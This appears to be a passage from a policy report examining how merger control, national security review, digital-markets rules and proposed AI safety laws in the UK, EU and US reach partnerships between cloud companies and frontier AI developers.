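In November 2026 the culture secretary used this flexibility again when she intervened in Sky's planned purchase of ITV's media business, partly to protect the range and quality of on-demand programmes. The law did not yet include this ground for intervention, so she promised legislation to add it, according to the CMA's *Sky / ITV merger inquiry* (2026). A minister could presumably do the same for AI safety and then demand safety commitments in return for approving a merger.

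That would not have helped with Microsoft and OpenAI, because a public interest notice normally requires a deal that the CMA can review, and the CMA found no new merger. Non-exclusive partnerships with non-voting shares would often fall outside the minister's power for the same reason.

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 is better suited to partnerships because it covers acquisitions of material influence as well as control, and can apply to technology licences. A minister can normally call in a deal within six months of learning of it, but no later than five years after completion. In 2022 the government used the act to stop the University of Manchester licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company.

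The government can attach any condition that is necessary and proportionate to reduce a risk to national security. It could probably require a developer to protect its models from theft, or keep a foreign partner's staff away from them. It could not use the act to improve a chatbot's treatment of children. The act applies only to deals since November 2020, so it does not cover Microsoft's original acquisition of influence over OpenAI.

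A US government committee can impose security conditions on investments by foreigners, but it has no equivalent power over the stakes Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold in American AI developers, because those companies are American.

### Digital-markets rules and cloud inquiries

When merger control cannot reach a partnership, an authority may be able to regulate the partner's conduct instead. The EU's Digital Markets Act regulates the conduct of "gatekeepers", very large companies that run important services such as search engines, app stores and operating systems. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft are gatekeepers for some of their services. The act lists cloud computing and virtual assistants as services it can cover, but has no separate category for AI models.

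In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should be designated as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, and aimed to finish both investigations in about a year. It also opened an inquiry into whether the act's existing obligations suit the cloud market. A designation could make it easier for an AI developer to move between clouds, regardless of its contract with its partner, but it would not create a duty to test models.

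The act also requires gatekeepers to tell the Commission about any planned merger with another digital company, even if the target has almost no turnover. Member states can use these reports when they decide whether to refer a deal. But the act uses the normal EU definition of a merger, so a gatekeeper does not have to report a partnership that gives it no decisive influence over the other company.

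In Britain, the CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in general search in October 2025, and gave both Google and Apple that status in mobile platforms later that month. The search decision covered AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results, but not the Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the CMA proposed letting publishers keep their content out of these summaries. A competition authority can therefore change how a company uses AI without reviewing a merger, though it does so to protect fair dealing and choice, not to prevent disasters.

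In July 2025, the CMA's cloud inquiry found that competition in cloud services was not working well and recommended that the CMA consider strategic market status for Amazon and Microsoft. The CMA is now investigating Microsoft, and by law it normally has nine months to complete an investigation of this kind.

This status also strengthens merger control in one respect. A company that has it must report certain deals worth at least £25 million that bring its share of the stock or votes in a company with a UK connection to 15%. Google held about 13.4% of Anthropic after the share offering in November 2026. If Google bought enough new shares to reach 15%, it would probably have to tell the CMA first and wait a few days. The CMA would still have to show material influence before it could review the purchase as a merger.

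Consumer law can have faster effects. In November 2026 Meta launched Muse in the UK. Muse is an AI agent that carries out tasks for people. The CMA had discussed the launch with Meta for several weeks, and Meta changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer (CMA, 2026). The CMA also joined three other regulators in a letter to ministers about the responsible development of such agents. In this case a competition authority influenced both an AI product and the advice that ministers receive, but no merger was involved.

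### Political pressure on the authorities

Governments can also influence how strictly authorities apply existing law. In January 2025 British ministers replaced the CMA's chair with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business. In May they issued a formal "steer" asking the CMA to support growth and investment. Cleary Gottlieb's *UK Competition Update* (2026) reports that the CMA then became less interventionist in global mergers and more open to remedies that regulate a company's behaviour.

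In a response to the culture department, the CMA listed its recent revisions to guidance. One, made in August 2025, matters for partnerships because it covers the lowest level of control that can give rise to a merger. The CMA also revised its remedies guidance that October, and in January 2026 it asked for evidence on how it assesses the benefits of mergers.

Some critics saw the Microsoft and OpenAI decision as part of this change. The campaign group Foxglove pointed out that the CMA closed the case within weeks of Gurr's arrival, after considering the partnership for more than a year. The timing is suspicious but weak evidence of interference, because CMA officials, not the chair, normally make phase 1 decisions. The CMA had also closed its cases on Mistral and Anthropic before the chair changed, and OpenAI obtained more freedom to buy compute that January. Political pressure could still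 have affected a close judgement about control, for which the CMA admitted there was no clear line.

The US Department of Justice declined to comment on its inquiry into Nvidia and Hugging Face but said it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", Stan reported. "Super Intelligence" is the White House's term for AI. The statement could mean that the department will go easy on AI companies, or that officials think competition in chips is the best way to advance AI. The second reading may fit because the department was investigating two of Nvidia's deals at the time.

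Even if such signals change merger decisions, they may have no effect on AI rules. A government that wants more AI investment has reason both to relax merger control and to postpone safety legislation. The two policies would then change together without either causing the other.

### How ministers set a merger review aside

The rescue of TalkTalk, a British broadband company, is the clearest recent example of ministers putting another goal ahead of competition. TalkTalk was insolvent, and BT, its much larger rival, wanted to buy it. BT's chief executive was reportedly asking the government for assurances that a deal would not lead to a full competition investigation (Telecompaper, *BT in talks with UK govt about possible TalkTalk acquisition*).

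BT announced its purchase of TalkTalk on 5 October 2026. The culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, issued a public interest notice the same day and gave the CMA two weeks to report (Young, 2026, *Nandy intervenes in BT's TalkTalk deal, citing risk to life*). TalkTalk's networks carried emergency calls and connected hospitals and medical alarms, so people could have died if they had suddenly failed. The CMA temporarily stopped BT from combining the two businesses (Law360, *BT, TalkTalk Ordered To Pause Merger Amid CMA Probe*), but the government then let the rescue go ahead.

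Other companies soon tried to benefit. According to Law360's *Virgin Media Owners Ask CMA To Revisit UK Fiber Biz Deal*, the owners of Virgin Media O2 asked the CMA to reconsider its objection to their own $2.7 billion broadband deal because the government had given BT a "free pass".

A failing frontier developer could present ministers with a similar choice. If hospitals and government departments relied on its models, its cloud partner might be the only company able to keep those models running at short notice. Ministers could then approve a takeover that the CMA would otherwise block, and could also ask for safety commitments if they had a legal ground for doing so. The comparison is imperfect because customers can switch to another AI model more easily than a hospital can replace its phone lines. But the case shows how quickly a government can act when it thinks a competition review is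 too risky.

### Rules that act on developers directly

The main American proposals of 2026 avoid these problems by regulating developers whether or not they have made a deal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

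A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress was weaker. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), under the draft the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates preferred the main bill already before Congress.

The table compares these ideas with existing powers.

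| Power | Does it need a deal? | Can it require safety measures? | Can it stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK merger control | Yes | Only to restore competition | Only indirectly, by blocking the money or compute |
| UK public interest notice | Yes | Perhaps, if Parliament approved AI safety as a ground | Only indirectly |
| UK national security review | Yes, though a licence can be enough | Yes, to reduce a security risk | Probably only indirectly |
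| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | Yes, mainly through the developer's own published framework | No |
| EU AI Act | No | Yes | No, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| Amodei's November proposal | No | Yes | Yes |

Developers have begun some of this voluntarily. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The evaluators would check safety practices and report incidents. METR's experience suggests that a law should specify what evaluators may publish, or at least who in government can see the evidence a developer removes.

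Another proposal would replace compute with a measure of the model itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A developer would not cross a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its AI. Developers could not use more efficient algorithms to get around such a limit, as they can with a limit on compute. But Kaplan warns that pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning.

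Partnership contracts could still create gaps in direct regulation. Microsoft, for example, retains a licence to OpenAI's technology. If the government ordered OpenAI not to train a more powerful model, Microsoft might be able to develop one from the same technology unless the order covered Microsoft too.

SB 53 partly addresses this problem because it counts the compute used for an original model as well as for later changes to it. A partner that modified a developer's frontier model could therefore arguably become a frontier developer itself. A law that can block training would need a clearer rule about licensees, and the FTC's findings on partners' licences would be useful to its drafters.
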